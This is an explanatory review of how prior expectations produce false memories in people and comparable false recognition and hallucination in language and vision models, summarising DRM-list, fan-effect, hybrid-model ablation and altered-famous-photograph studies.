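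The researchers then scored the first group's expectations as if they were memories of the photographs. The first object people named was correct 85% of the time, and even after 16 guesses, more than 55% were correct. Hemmer and Persaud report that average accuracy over the first six answers was above 70% for these guesses and only somewhat higher, above 85%, for people who had seen the picture.

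People who had seen the photographs made few errors. About 9% of their reports of highly expected objects were wrong, compared with 18% for unexpected ones. Brewer and Treyens's office showed the opposite pattern, with false memories mostly of typical objects. The error rate was lower for expected objects in the photographs because a typical object that someone names without remembering it is probably there if the scene is unaltered.

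Steyvers and Hemmer therefore argue that rooms staged without a typical object give a misleading picture of everyday memory. The nearest equivalent among the photographs was a dining room that happened to have no tablecloth. Nineteen percent of people recalled one anyway, compared with the 30% who recalled the missing books in 1981. The comparison is loose because it relies on one object in one photograph, and because the 1981 students had stood in a real room and mostly did not expect a test.

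The 9% is also a different measure from the 30%. It is how often a report of a typical object is wrong, which depends on how often such objects are missing, whereas the 30% is how often people report a particular object when it *is* missing. Staged rooms exaggerate how often prior knowledge misleads people in daily life, but the tablecloth suggests that people make the same kind of error when an ordinary room is unusual. Three people named books while looking at the photograph of the office, which contained things that resembled books, so some of the students in the 1981 study may have misperceived the room rather than misremembered it.

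*Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* (Bainbridge, Hall and Baker, 2019) found even fewer additions. Thirty people studied 30 photographs for ten seconds each, spent 11 minutes on a task with numbers, and then drew as many of the scenes as they could. Over the whole experiment, they added an average of only 1.8 objects that had not been in the photographs, or 0.19 per drawing. Another group, who drew from names such as "kitchen" without seeing any photographs, added 58. The people drawing from memory were therefore not simply drawing a standard kitchen. However, they recalled only about 12 of the 30 scenes, presumably the ones they remembered best and had least need to fill in.

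Rational gap-filling also requires roughly accurate expectations. Hemmer and Persaud argue that people's expectations meet this standard, and point to research in which people gave good average estimates of life spans, film running times and how long cakes take to bake. But in *Estimations of object frequency are frequently overestimated*, Greene (2016) compared people's estimates of how often objects appear in various scenes with counts from labelled photographs, and found that the estimates were too high by an average of 32% across six experiments. People agreed closely with each other, so their shared schemas seem to exaggerate how common typical objects are.

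The photographs may be partly responsible for the apparent bias, as Greene acknowledges. Only 60% of the bathroom photographs showed a toilet, which reflects how photographers frame bathrooms more than how many bathrooms have toilets. But if the bias is real, it weakens the case for filling gaps from prior knowledge. If only 60% of offices had telephones and the visitor with a poor memory assumed 90%, the visitor would estimate a 0.83 probability that the office had one, when the correct figure was 0.44.

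### Do schemas and memories combine or compete?

The Bayesian account implies that people combine what they remember with what they expect. Ramey and colleagues contrast it with two other proposals. In one, schemas and memories of particular events complement each other, so people do best when they have both. In the other, the two compete, so people who draw more on one draw less on the other.

Much of the case for competition comes from brain research. According to *SLIMM*, a model described in the 2024 review *To update or to create?*, new information that fits a schema activates the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This inhibits the medial temporal lobe, which supports memory for new and unexpected events. If that is right, a typical object may leave a weaker memory trace of its own. In the telephone example, this would make it more likely that a telephone was there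 but left no memory, which is when relying on the prior makes most sense.

The behavioural evidence fits both competition and Bayesian combination. Ramey and colleagues found that expectations mattered less as memory for a scene grew stronger, and the result held up in a second group of participants. Expectations had a smaller effect even for scenes that people had seen but felt sure were new than for scenes that really were new. Ramey and colleagues regard this as direct behavioural evidence of competition, but the weighted average predicts a similar decline because w shrinks as memory becomes more precise.

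Looking at where the wrong answers fall is a more informative test. If people averaged a memory of a pan on a chair with their expectation that pans sit on stoves, they might place the pan somewhere in between. In one scene that Ramey and colleagues examined closely, most people chose a spot near the true location and others chose the usual one, which looks more like choosing than averaging. But Bayes' rule can also produce such choices, because someone who knows that pans are rarely found in mid-air between a chair and a stove has no reason to put one there. Combining memory with expectation has to look like averaging only for quantities that vary smoothly, such as the size of an apple.

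People who recollected a scene, but not where its oddly placed object had been, still avoided the usual place. This is harder to explain with a simple average. Ramey and colleagues suggest that these people remembered that the object had been somewhere odd. They could then use what they knew about odd places in the experiment instead of their general knowledge of kitchens, which fits Hemmer and Steyvers's idea that people have priors at several levels.

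Expectations could also become more influential over time, either because the schema grows stronger or because memories of particular events fade. *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary* (Tompary, Zhou and Davachi, 2020) separated these possibilities by teaching people a new schema. Participants learned where pictures belonged on a ring, with most animals near one point and most objects near the opposite point. They took one memory test immediately and another either a day or a week later.

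After a week, people remembered the locations less precisely, and the usual location for each category influenced their answers more. After a day, neither had changed reliably. To measure the schema itself, the researchers also asked people to guess where new pictures would go. The one-week group placed them further from the centre of the category than the one-day group did, so their knowledge of the schema had faded too. They still relied on it more, apparently because their memories of individual pictures had faded faster. This fits the formula, in which w depends on how precise the prior is relative to memory. The evidence that the schema's influence grew more over a week than over a day is weaker, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But in both groups, the schema had more influence on low-confidence memories, which also suggests that memory strength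 matters more than elapsed time.

Sometimes a schema helps people find a real memory instead of filling in for a missing one. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* discusses an experiment in which people saw objects paired with scenes, such as chalk with a classroom or a soup ladle with a tennis court. Someone who later sees the chalk can think of places where chalk is common and recognise "classroom" as the one they saw. This strategy makes memory for typical pairs look better, but the answer still depends on what the person saw. More accurate answers about typical things therefore don't prove that people were guessing.

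### Reporting a guess as a memory

By Bayes' rule, the visitor with a poor memory should be 83% confident that the office had a telephone. "There was probably a telephone" fairly states that belief. "I saw a telephone" is a claim about the visitor's own experience, and the 83% probability does not make it true. In 17% of such cases there was no telephone, and in the rest there was one but the visitor has no memory of seeing it.

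Whether the visitor should mention the telephone at all also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly reporting an object is nine times as bad as leaving out one that was there, the visitor should mention only objects that are at least 90% likely to have been present, and so should leave out the telephone. Steyvers and Hemmer's participants could stop listing objects whenever they wanted, and they stopped when about one answer in ten was wrong, which suggests that people control their accuracy in this way. The threshold should be higher for a witness statement than for a conversation about a colleague's office.

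A listener who already thinks there is a 90% chance of a telephone learns nothing from the first visitor's "yes", because that visitor would have said "yes" in any office, but the careful visitor's "yes" should raise the listener's confidence to over 99%. The two answers sound identical, so a visitor who presents a guess as a memory leads the listener to count the same general knowledge twice, once as their own expectation and again as an eyewitness report.

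## Do language models falsely recognise words that fit a list?

The DRM task is easy to give to a language model because it consists only of words. The experimenter puts a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired" into the context and asks whether "sleep" was on it. People accept most of these lures, which fit the list but were not on it. Published average acceptance rates for language models range from zero to about 45%, and researchers disagree about whether the errors resemble human ones.

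### Results with the list in the context

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, a total of 120 words. The test had 48 words: 24 from the lists, the eight lures, and 16 words connected with four lists the model had not seen. In one condition, the model solved some arithmetic problems before the test, as people often do in such experiments. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word with or without the arithmetic, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Two small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) rejected every lure.

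De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open-weight families, using 30 versions of the prompt that differed in wording, punctuation and spacing. They put all the lists in the opening message and then asked about one word per message to see whether accuracy would fall as the conversation went on, but it did not. Their appendix gives 18 lures, although the main text mentions only 12 lists.

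The largest study, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. Two other studies asked about one list at a time. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted none of the lures for 24 published lists in any of five runs. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found no false recognition in six newer models until the researchers removed part of what the models had stored.

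| Study | Model | Lures accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
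| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| Afendulev and colleagues | Six Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models | 0% | 0% |
| Hou and colleagues | Average of 54 models | 45% | 29% |

The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

### Do the results conflict?

Many of the differences are less impressive than they look because the studies used few lures. Each test of GPT-4.1 had eight, so one lure is 12.5%, and the model accepted slightly less than one per test. It accepted lures about six percentage points more often than other unstudied words, a difference of about half a lure. Repeating the test would show how consistently the model accepts those eight words, but not how it would treat other lures. The same limit applies to the 540 answers about lures that de Langis and colleagues collected from each model, because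 they all concern the same 18 words. Afendulev and colleagues used 100 lists per run, but drew them from the published norms, so many presumably share a lure.

Cao's results for small models do not contradict de Langis's finding that smaller models make more errors. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 6.8% of its lures. At that rate, a model shown eight lures would accept about half of one on average, so a similar model could easily accept none.

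Qwen2 7B accepted lures most often in de Langis's study, but it accepted unrelated words just as often. This reflects a tendency to accept any word, not a DRM effect. Gemma 2 9B showed the study's clearest DRM effect, accepting a fifth of the lures and none of the unrelated words.

Hou and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the others. Their average partly reflects models that could not do the task, since only 21 of the 54 accepted studied words significantly more often than unstudied ones. But false recognition was stronger among these 21, which accepted lures about 40 percentage points more often than new words, compared with 46 points in people. The nine models with at least 27 billion weights showed a difference of about 35 points, whereas de Langis's three models in that range accepted almost no lures.

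Prompts may account for some of this. De Langis and colleagues found that the wording and format of a prompt affected accuracy, and the studies that found no errors with one list at a time asked directly whether a word was "in the list". That wording directs the model to check the text, while a request to judge words "old" or "new" may not. This is only a guess, since nobody has run the same models on the same lists with both kinds of question. The lists are also famous, and Hou and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on published test materials, though they did not check for this. A model trained on accounts of the experiment might reject "sleep" because those accounts say it was not on the list, or accept it because it so often appears beside the listed words.

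Cao and colleagues call GPT-4.1's errors highly consistent with the human effect. The errors go in the same direction, but people accept most lures, while GPT-4.1 accepted about one in nine. The effect was closer to human size in the 21 models that passed Hou and colleagues' minimum standard. Across all 54 models, a warning about the lures lowered acceptance by five percentage points, the same as in people, and it would be useful to make this comparison for the 21 models alone. But Hou and colleagues argue that a shared direction is weak evidence of a shared process, because models that matched the direction of human effects on other tests often made quite different errors from people.

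GPT-4.1 is the only closed model in these studies, and newer models surpassed it long ago. Hou and colleagues tested only open models, so their averages are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### An open-book test

People in a DRM experiment hear the list and then answer from memory, but in all the model studies that describe their setup, the list stays in the context while the model answers. Most language models use a mechanism called *attention*, which compares each token being processed with the earlier tokens and draws information from the relevant ones. The "sleep" in the question has an exact match in the list only if "sleep" was on it, however many related words the list contains.

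A person who could look at the printed list during the test would also do very well. Arithmetic made no difference to GPT-4.1's recognition of the studied words because, for a model, a delay only adds text after the list. Barman and colleagues make the same point about Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score, noting that the model, unlike human memory, has a literal record of the words.

A low error rate on an open-book test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do if it had to rely on a general impression of the list. Gemma 2 9B's errors are more informative because it accepted lures while it still had the list available, so forgetting cannot explain them. Its knowledge that "sleep" goes with "bed" and "tired" apparently outweighed the word's absence from the list.

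A model can have the text available and still use it incorrectly. Barman and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B a target fact among other facts of similar meaning and asked for the target. The model was almost always wrong with more than 200 competing facts but almost always right with fewer than 100, and a single DRM list has only 15 words.

### Comparing words by similarity

An *embedding model* turns a word or passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. After training, texts with similar meanings have similar directions. *Cosine similarity*, the usual measure of closeness, is 1 when two directions are identical and decreases as they differ more. Many search systems use it to find passages related to a question.

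Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used such a model as a simple memory. They counted a word as recognised if its similarity to the stored list exceeded a threshold. At the threshold they set, 0.82, the model accepted no unrelated words but accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and suggest that human false memories have a similar geometric cause.

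The match is less close than it looks because the 55% is a rate of false *recall*. Recognition tests are much more like applying a threshold, and people accept more than 55% of lures on them. The result also depends on the embedding model. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues compared each word with the average vector of its list. They again got 58.3% with the same embedding model, at a threshold of 0.864, but 20.8%, or five lures, with a smaller one.

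*The Price of Meaning* also gives a mathematical argument that some lures are impossible to exclude. Let φ(x) be the vector for word x, and suppose the system gives each word the score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a fixed vector for the query. It accepts a word if f(x) is at least τ, the threshold. Now suppose the lure c lies exactly at a weighted average of the listed words:

φ(c) = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₖφ(xₖ)

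where the weights a₁ to aₖ are not negative and add up to 1. The lure's score is then the same weighted average of the listed words' scores:

f(c) = a₁f(x₁) + … + aₖf(xₖ) ≥ τ

If the system accepts every listed word, each scores at least τ, so their weighted average does too. A lure located at that average is therefore also accepted. If the lure is a small distance δ from the average, the system still accepts it provided every listed word scores more than δ above τ (for a w of length 1). Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures were close enough for this to apply.

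But the argument applies only to systems that score every word against one fixed vector. A system could instead compare the test word with each stored word and take the best match, so a listed word would match its own stored copy perfectly. *The Geometry of Forgetting* reports scores for four lists, with listed words at 1.000 and lures between 0.819 and 0.835. A threshold of 0.9 would accept every listed word and reject all four lures. The 58.3% therefore depends on a threshold that was chosen only to reject unrelated words and could have been much higher.

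A similarity threshold is a reasonable model of one part of recognition, the sense that a word fits what came before. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, this is close to judging from gist alone. The threshold does not model how a person tries to work out whether they heard "sleep" or only thought of it, and it cannot explain false recall, because the system never produces a word. The lures' high scores are unsurprising, since embedding models learn from text in which associated words often occur together.

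The finding matters more for search systems than for the theory of human memory. A system that retrieves by meaning can return a passage that is related to the question but does not answer it. Barman and colleagues found that a keyword search accepted no lures, but its results agreed with those of the meaning-based search on only 15.5% of queries. Switching to keywords to avoid the error would therefore lose much of what makes searching by meaning useful.

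### Removing part of a model's memory

A closed-book test would remove the exact record of the list and leave the model with a summary. Afendulev and colleagues came close to this with *hybrid* models, which store their context in two forms.

The *attention cache* holds a separate entry for each token of the context in each attention layer. It grows with the text and lets the model look up particular items. The model updates the *recurrent state* with each new token, but the state's size is fixed, so information about the whole list shares the same limited space. Designers combine the two because attention needs a lot of computing resources when the text is long.

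The researchers had the model read a list once and saved the resulting cache and recurrent state. To test the cache alone, they restored it and set the recurrent state to zero, and to test the state alone, they restored it without the cache. The model then read a question such as "Was the exact word 'sleep' in the list?" in the normal way, so any information about the list had to come from the part they had restored.

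The procedure can fail without any visible sign. Standard software for some hybrid models does not use a restored recurrent state when it processes a whole question at once, so the model answers as if it had never seen a list. The researchers therefore checked that restoring the state changed the model's output probabilities. In one model, restoring the state did so only when they fed in the question one token at a time.

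Each run used 100 lists of eight to ten related words with the lure missing, 100 lists unrelated to the word in the question, and 100 lists that included it. The table shows how often each model's answer was "yes".

| Model | State only: lure | State only: unrelated word | State only: listed word | Cache only: lure | Cache only: unrelated word | Cache only: listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
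| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% | 20% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 11% | 86% |

With both forms of memory, all six models rejected every lure and recognised at least 97% of listed words. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 89% of lures, 93% of listed words and 1% of unrelated words. These figures are close to the 84%, 86% and 2% in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

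The division is less clear in other models. Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the unrelated words with only the cache, so removing the state seems to have made it answer "yes" too readily. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures with either form of memory alone. In at least some models, the state also kept some information about the exact words. With the state alone, Falcon-H1-34B accepted 100% of the listed words and 72% of the lures. The researchers ran the two largest models only once and the other four three times.

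Other tests show more clearly what each form of memory contributes. When the researchers asked four of the models to look up an entry in a short dictionary, the models usually succeeded with the cache alone but never with the state alone. The reverse was true of instructions about style. After reading "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the requested language, but answered an ordinary greeting in English. With only the state, it replied in French.

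This resembles fuzzy-trace theory's separation of verbatim and gist memory, with the cache as verbatim memory and the state as gist. The resemblance is loose, since the state also affects how a model produces language. Human verbatim memory also fades and leaves gist behind, whereas an intact hybrid model still has its cache when the question is asked. Its answers therefore don't show the state's confusion of related words.

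Afendulev and colleagues also tested whether the state wrongly combines parts of different words. For example, a list might contain "sunflower" and "moonlight" but not "sunlight". With the state alone, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these recombined words. It accepted 18% of words when only the first part had appeared in the list, 5% when only the second had, and 10% when the word was unrelated to the list. Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B also made the most errors when both parts were present, though at lower rates. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words but also 68% of unrelated ones, and Qwen3.5-27B accepted about half whether the list contained one part or both. The evidence that the state loses information about which parts belonged together is therefore reasonably good for the smaller models and absent for Qwen3.5-27B.

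A hybrid model always updates its cache and state together, so removing one puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training. The researchers caution that some of the model's errors may come from this mismatch rather than from what the remaining memory lacks.

To address this, they combined the cache from one context with the state from another, so that neither was empty. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. The models gave the dictionary entry from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested by the context that supplied the state. In three of the four main models, both were right at least 99% of the time. This strongly supports the division between looking things up and following style instructions. But the test did not involve word lists, so the high rates of false recognition still depend on the more disruptive method.

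### False alarms that typicality cannot explain

The model falsely recognised "sunlight" at least partly because the word recombines familiar parts of "sunflower" and "moonlight", which were on the list. "Sunlight" does not fit that list the way "sleep" fits a list about beds. Cao and colleagues studied this kind of error with meaningless items.

The experiment is based on the *fan effect*, the finding that people have more trouble recognising a fact when its parts also appear in many other facts. Someone who has learned that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church and the lawyer is in the bank will find each of these facts harder to verify. The *fan* of "lawyer" is three because the lawyer has been paired with three places.

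Cao and colleagues first tested GPT-4.1 on 32 ordinary pairs of people and places. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of one to 91.5% at a fan of two. They then generated nonsense names for objects and locations and paired them so that each name appeared in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 pairs. The model studied 980 pairs and was tested on those pairs and 980 new combinations of the same names. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh names.

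GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of the new combinations at a fan of one and 52.5% at a fan of 20, increasingly treating any two familiar names as a pair it had seen. Its recognition of pairs it had studied hardly changed, going from 97.0% to 98.8%.

The probabilities behind the answers show the same thing. For each test pair q, the researchers calculated

a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

which is positive when the model favours "old" and negative when it favours "new". For new combinations, the average rose from about −4.7 at a fan of one to about 0 at a fan of 20, where the model on average favoured neither answer. For studied pairs it stayed well above zero, rising from about 6.6 to 8.3.

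The model made these errors by misreading the evidence in its context. Typicality cannot explain them, because the names were newly invented and training could not have taught the model which ones belong together. A model that accepts an absent item may therefore be confusing items it was shown, and researchers need to rule this out before they attribute the error to its general knowledge.

Cao and colleagues cite human studies that show a similar rise in false alarms, over a much smaller range. In a study by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross (1983), people's false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of one to 22% at a fan of four. In another, by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett (1977), they rose from 3% at a fan of one to 7% at a fan of two. People in that study also recognised fewer of the studied pairs at the higher fan, whereas GPT-4.1 did not.

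GPT-4.1's false alarm rate also rose during the test, from 12.7% in the first block of questions to 64.9% in the last, even though every studied pair was still in its context. This shows that an open-book test can become very hard. All the questions and answers stayed in one growing context, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer context from that of a later position in the test. The rise does not explain the fan effect, because the researchers mixed pairs with different fans in random order.

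## Do vision models report what is usual when the image shows something else?

A photograph of a kitchen or a famous face calls up a model's detailed knowledge of what usually goes with it, whereas a nonsense name gives the model nothing to expect. This knowledge can cause errors. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Anna Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning programs mentioned objects missing from a picture, often ones that commonly occur alongside the objects it did show.

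Their measure, CHAIR, is still in use. It compares the objects named in a caption with those people have labelled in the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to captions that six open-weight models wrote for 5,000 everyday photographs. Depending on the model, 15% to 26% of the objects named were absent from the image. The most recent model, Gemma-4-E4B, had the lowest rate. All six are small, so the strongest current models may well do better.

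Some of these errors are probably misperceptions. Chen and colleagues looked for the others by replacing the photograph with a blank grey image, keeping the caption, and checking whether the model still predicted the same absent object at the same point. If it did, the error did not depend on the photograph. It could still depend on the caption, since a caption that already mentions a plate and a knife makes "fork" likely.

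Models also tend to name absent objects late in a caption. A model might be inferring them from the objects it has already named, or it might leave small, hard-to-see things until last and make more mistakes about them. When Chen and colleagues asked for the least obvious objects first, the errors moved towards the beginning, which favours the second explanation. A caption error on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on its prior. Pictures in which researchers have deliberately changed one thing provide stronger evidence.

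### Famous pictures with one false detail

Mandela-Bench, the source of the altered Kennedy photograph, contains 1,507 altered versions of well-known images, including news and sports photographs, film stills and paintings. Bao and colleagues altered 1,359 of them so that each contradicts one checkable fact. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, stands among the photographers as Diego Maradona lifts the 1986 World Cup. In another, the emblem of the Nagano Winter Olympics reads "Nagoya".

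The other 148 are controls. The same editing program made the same kind of change, but the new element contradicts no fact. The control for the Maradona photograph has an unknown face in place of Orwell's. If models were spotting traces of the editing program, they would catch the controls as easily as the other edited images. The benchmark also includes 474 unaltered originals, so a model cannot do well by calling every famous picture fake.

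A model can say "fake" for a bad reason, such as supposedly odd lighting. Bao and colleagues therefore graded each explanation on five levels:

- **0:** the model did not call the altered image fake.
- **1:** it did, but gave only general or unverifiable reasons.
- **2:** it pointed to the altered part of the image.
- **3:** it also identified the person or thing that someone had inserted, removed or replaced.
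- **4:** it also stated the fact that the image contradicts.

Their main score, the *knowledge-grounded rate*, is the share of altered images on which a model reached level 3 or 4. Another language model graded the answers, and on a sample of 206 it agreed with human graders 95.2% of the time about whether an answer had reached level 3.

When models were asked only whether the picture was real or fake, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 46.6% and none of the other 35 reached 30%. The controls count towards the total but almost never earn credit, so the practical maximum is about 90%. GPT-5.6 called 40.9% of the altered images fake but reached level 3 on only 19.8%.

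A second version of the question told models to check the people, event and era against known facts. This raised Gemini's score to 55.1% and GPT-5.6's to 36.0%, and 29 of the 36 models gained between 3 and 16 points. But 27 models became worse at recognising authentic images. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on altered and on authentic images, rose by at most eight points and fell for 13 models. The instruction evidently made models use their knowledge more, but it also made them answer "fake" on less evidence.

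Models did much better with objects than with people. Gemini reached level 3 on 79.2% of the objects that did not belong, such as a jet airliner in a campaign print from 1900, but on only 27.5% of the altered images in the people category. Every other model scored below 10% on people. The three strongest models were right at least 80% of the time when asked in words alone whether someone like Orwell could have attended an event like the 1986 final, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the low scores for people. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models often failed to recognise the inserted face. That would be misperception, so the low scores do not by themselves show that the models relied on the prior.

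### Erasing the famous person

The most direct test of prior-driven reports reverses the procedure. In 132 images, as in the Kennedy photograph, a synthetic face replaces the famous person's. A model cannot recognise the new face as someone else's, so it can name the famous person only from knowledge of the original image or from the rest of the scene.

The table gives results for five models. The first column comes from asking who was in the picture, and the others come from asking whether it was real or fake. "Swaps" are versions of the same pictures with a different famous person inserted.

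| Model | Named the erased person | Named the erased person and called the picture real | Called erasures fake | Called swaps fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 72.7% | 44.7% | 21.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.2% | 32.6% | 53.0% | 71.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 62.1% | 37.1% | 30.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.3% | 53.8% | 10.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 52.6% |

Six of the 36 models named the erased person at least half the time. GPT-5.6's figure may be lower partly because it tends to avoid identifying people, since 42.4% of its answers included a statement that it could not identify someone.

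A model can be right to name the erased person. For example, to report that a face in a photograph is not Kennedy's, it must first identify him as the person who belongs there. When the question was about authenticity, Gemini named the erased person in 74.2% of its answers, but in more than half of those it did not call the picture real. The second column is therefore the better measure of the error. Half of the 36 models named the erased person and accepted the picture as real on at least a quarter of the items.

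Models detected swaps much more often than erasures. The swaps had changed more of the surrounding picture, which might have made them easier to detect, but the gap remained when Bao and colleagues adjusted for this. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 17 models they could analyse. Apparently, a model can recognise a second famous face as the wrong person, but when the face is a stranger's, it can only detect that the right one is missing.

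In the face-alone test described earlier, Kimi-K3 often detected that the face was wrong, but it still accepted most of those photographs. Two Qwen models did much the same, accepting 68.0% and 69.8% of the photographs whose faces they had distinguished from the originals. Gemini passed the face test on 81 of 119 items and accepted only 29.6% of the full photographs for those items. GPT-5.6 also rejected nearly all the original faces, so its result shows only that it declines to identify people from their faces.

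A model can accept an altered photograph as genuine without mistaking the stranger for the famous person. On the items where it had told the faces apart, Kimi-K3 named the erased person in only 30.9% of its answers. Its answer about a 1948 photograph helps to explain this. The original shows President Harry Truman, newly re-elected, holding up a newspaper whose headline announced that he had lost. Given the version with a synthetic face, Kimi-K3 said that the man was not Truman, suggested that he was a broadcaster posing with the famous newspaper, and judged the photograph genuine. When asked separately who was in the picture, however, it named Truman.

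Only the second answer is a prior-driven report about the face. In the first, the model detected the conflict and gave a possible explanation for it, since a broadcaster could have posed with that newspaper. The rate at which models accept a photograph therefore overstates how often they substitute a remembered face for the one shown.

### Does recognising a picture stop a model from checking it?

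Bao and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge and can detect the altered detail, but fail to compare the two once they have recognised the picture. To test this, they made the pictures harder to recognise without touching the altered part. They used 145 images in which the inserted person stood away from the main figures, as Orwell does. The models were given either the whole picture or a crop showing the inserted person and a few people nearby, with or without a caption giving the true event and date. All versions used the prompt with the instruction to check against known facts.

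Cropping alone led some models to call many pictures fake, whether or not they had been altered. Kimi-K3 called 82.8% of the altered pictures fake when they were cropped, up from 35.9% when they were shown in full, but it also called about 43% of the unaltered crops fake. Comparing the full picture with the captioned crop is more informative, because the caption restores the historical context without the familiar composition.

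| Model | Balanced accuracy: full | Full with caption | Crop with caption | Level 3 or 4: full | Full with caption | Crop with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 35.2% | 33.1% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.2% | 71.5% | 76.8% | 14.5% | 13.1% | 16.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 76.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 64.4% | 61.4% | 74.6% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
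| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59.3% | 58.6% | 63.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

Twenty-one models recognised at least half of the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the alterations in the full pictures. All 21 had higher balanced accuracy on the captioned crops, by 0.2 to 18.7 points, and reached level 3 more often. Adding the same caption to the full picture did not help, as no model gained more than two correctly explained items out of 145.

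The models consistently explained more items correctly with the captioned crop, though some of the gains were tiny. GPT-5.6 went from 21 correct items to 24, and Kimi-K3 from 5 to 12. Even with this help, most models seldom named the person who did not belong.

Cropping also makes the inserted face a larger part of the picture, which might itself help a model identify Orwell, since Bao and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse on small details. Bao and colleagues point out that the crop hardly helped models that recognised fewer than half of the scenes (the median gain was 0.4 points). If size were all that mattered, these models should have benefited too. But most of them almost never identified an inserted person under any condition, so they had little chance to show an improvement. A better control would enlarge the face while leaving the scene recognisable.

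Some evidence does not depend on cropping. In full pictures with altered people, the odds that a model would catch the alteration were 0.65 times as high when it recognised the scene as when it did not. This analysis controlled for the prominence of the alteration and the type of picture, but recognised scenes may differ in other ways. There was no clear relationship between recognising the scene and catching alterations to objects, places or visible text. The true caption even helped GPT-5.6 catch false text and false details of events. The evidence that models recognise a scene instead of checking it is therefore reasonably good for people and weak for everything else.

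Recognition also made most models more likely to accept authentic pictures, by 9.1 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and 13.8 for Gemini. On the Bayesian view this is partly sensible, because most copies of a famous photograph are unaltered, so a picture that matches one is probably genuine. But good contrary evidence, such as a face the model can tell is not Kennedy's, should override that expectation.

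An experiment with false captions supports the idea that models use memorised information about a picture. Bao and colleagues labelled full pictures as showing a different event from the same era. Gemini and GPT-5.6 then classified more than 90% of the altered pictures as fake, but also more than 80% of the authentic ones. Their explanations identified the actual alteration no more often than before. Both models seem to have detected that the caption did not match the scene they recognised, and to have treated the mismatch as evidence that the picture was fake.

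Bao and colleagues did not test people on these images. The edits are hard to see, and many people would presumably miss them too, so the results show how models respond to edited versions of famous pictures, but not that models miss the edits more often than people do.

### A blue strawberry

With ordinary objects, models can be much more faithful to the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset from *counterfactual images*, which contradict what is usually true. They took pictures of objects with a typical colour on white backgrounds and changed the colour but kept the texture and shading, so that a strawberry became blue. For size, they paired objects that differ at least tenfold in reality and reversed which was larger, so that a fly appeared larger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 images with altered colours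 and 877 with altered sizes, each with an unaltered counterpart.

The researchers asked three models, each with about seven billion parameters, two kinds of question. Some were about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?" Others were about what is usual, such as "What color are most strawberries?", and their answers don't depend on the picture. The table gives the models' accuracy on the colour questions.

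| Model | "This": usual colour shown | "This": unusual colour shown | "Most": usual colour shown | "Most": unusual colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

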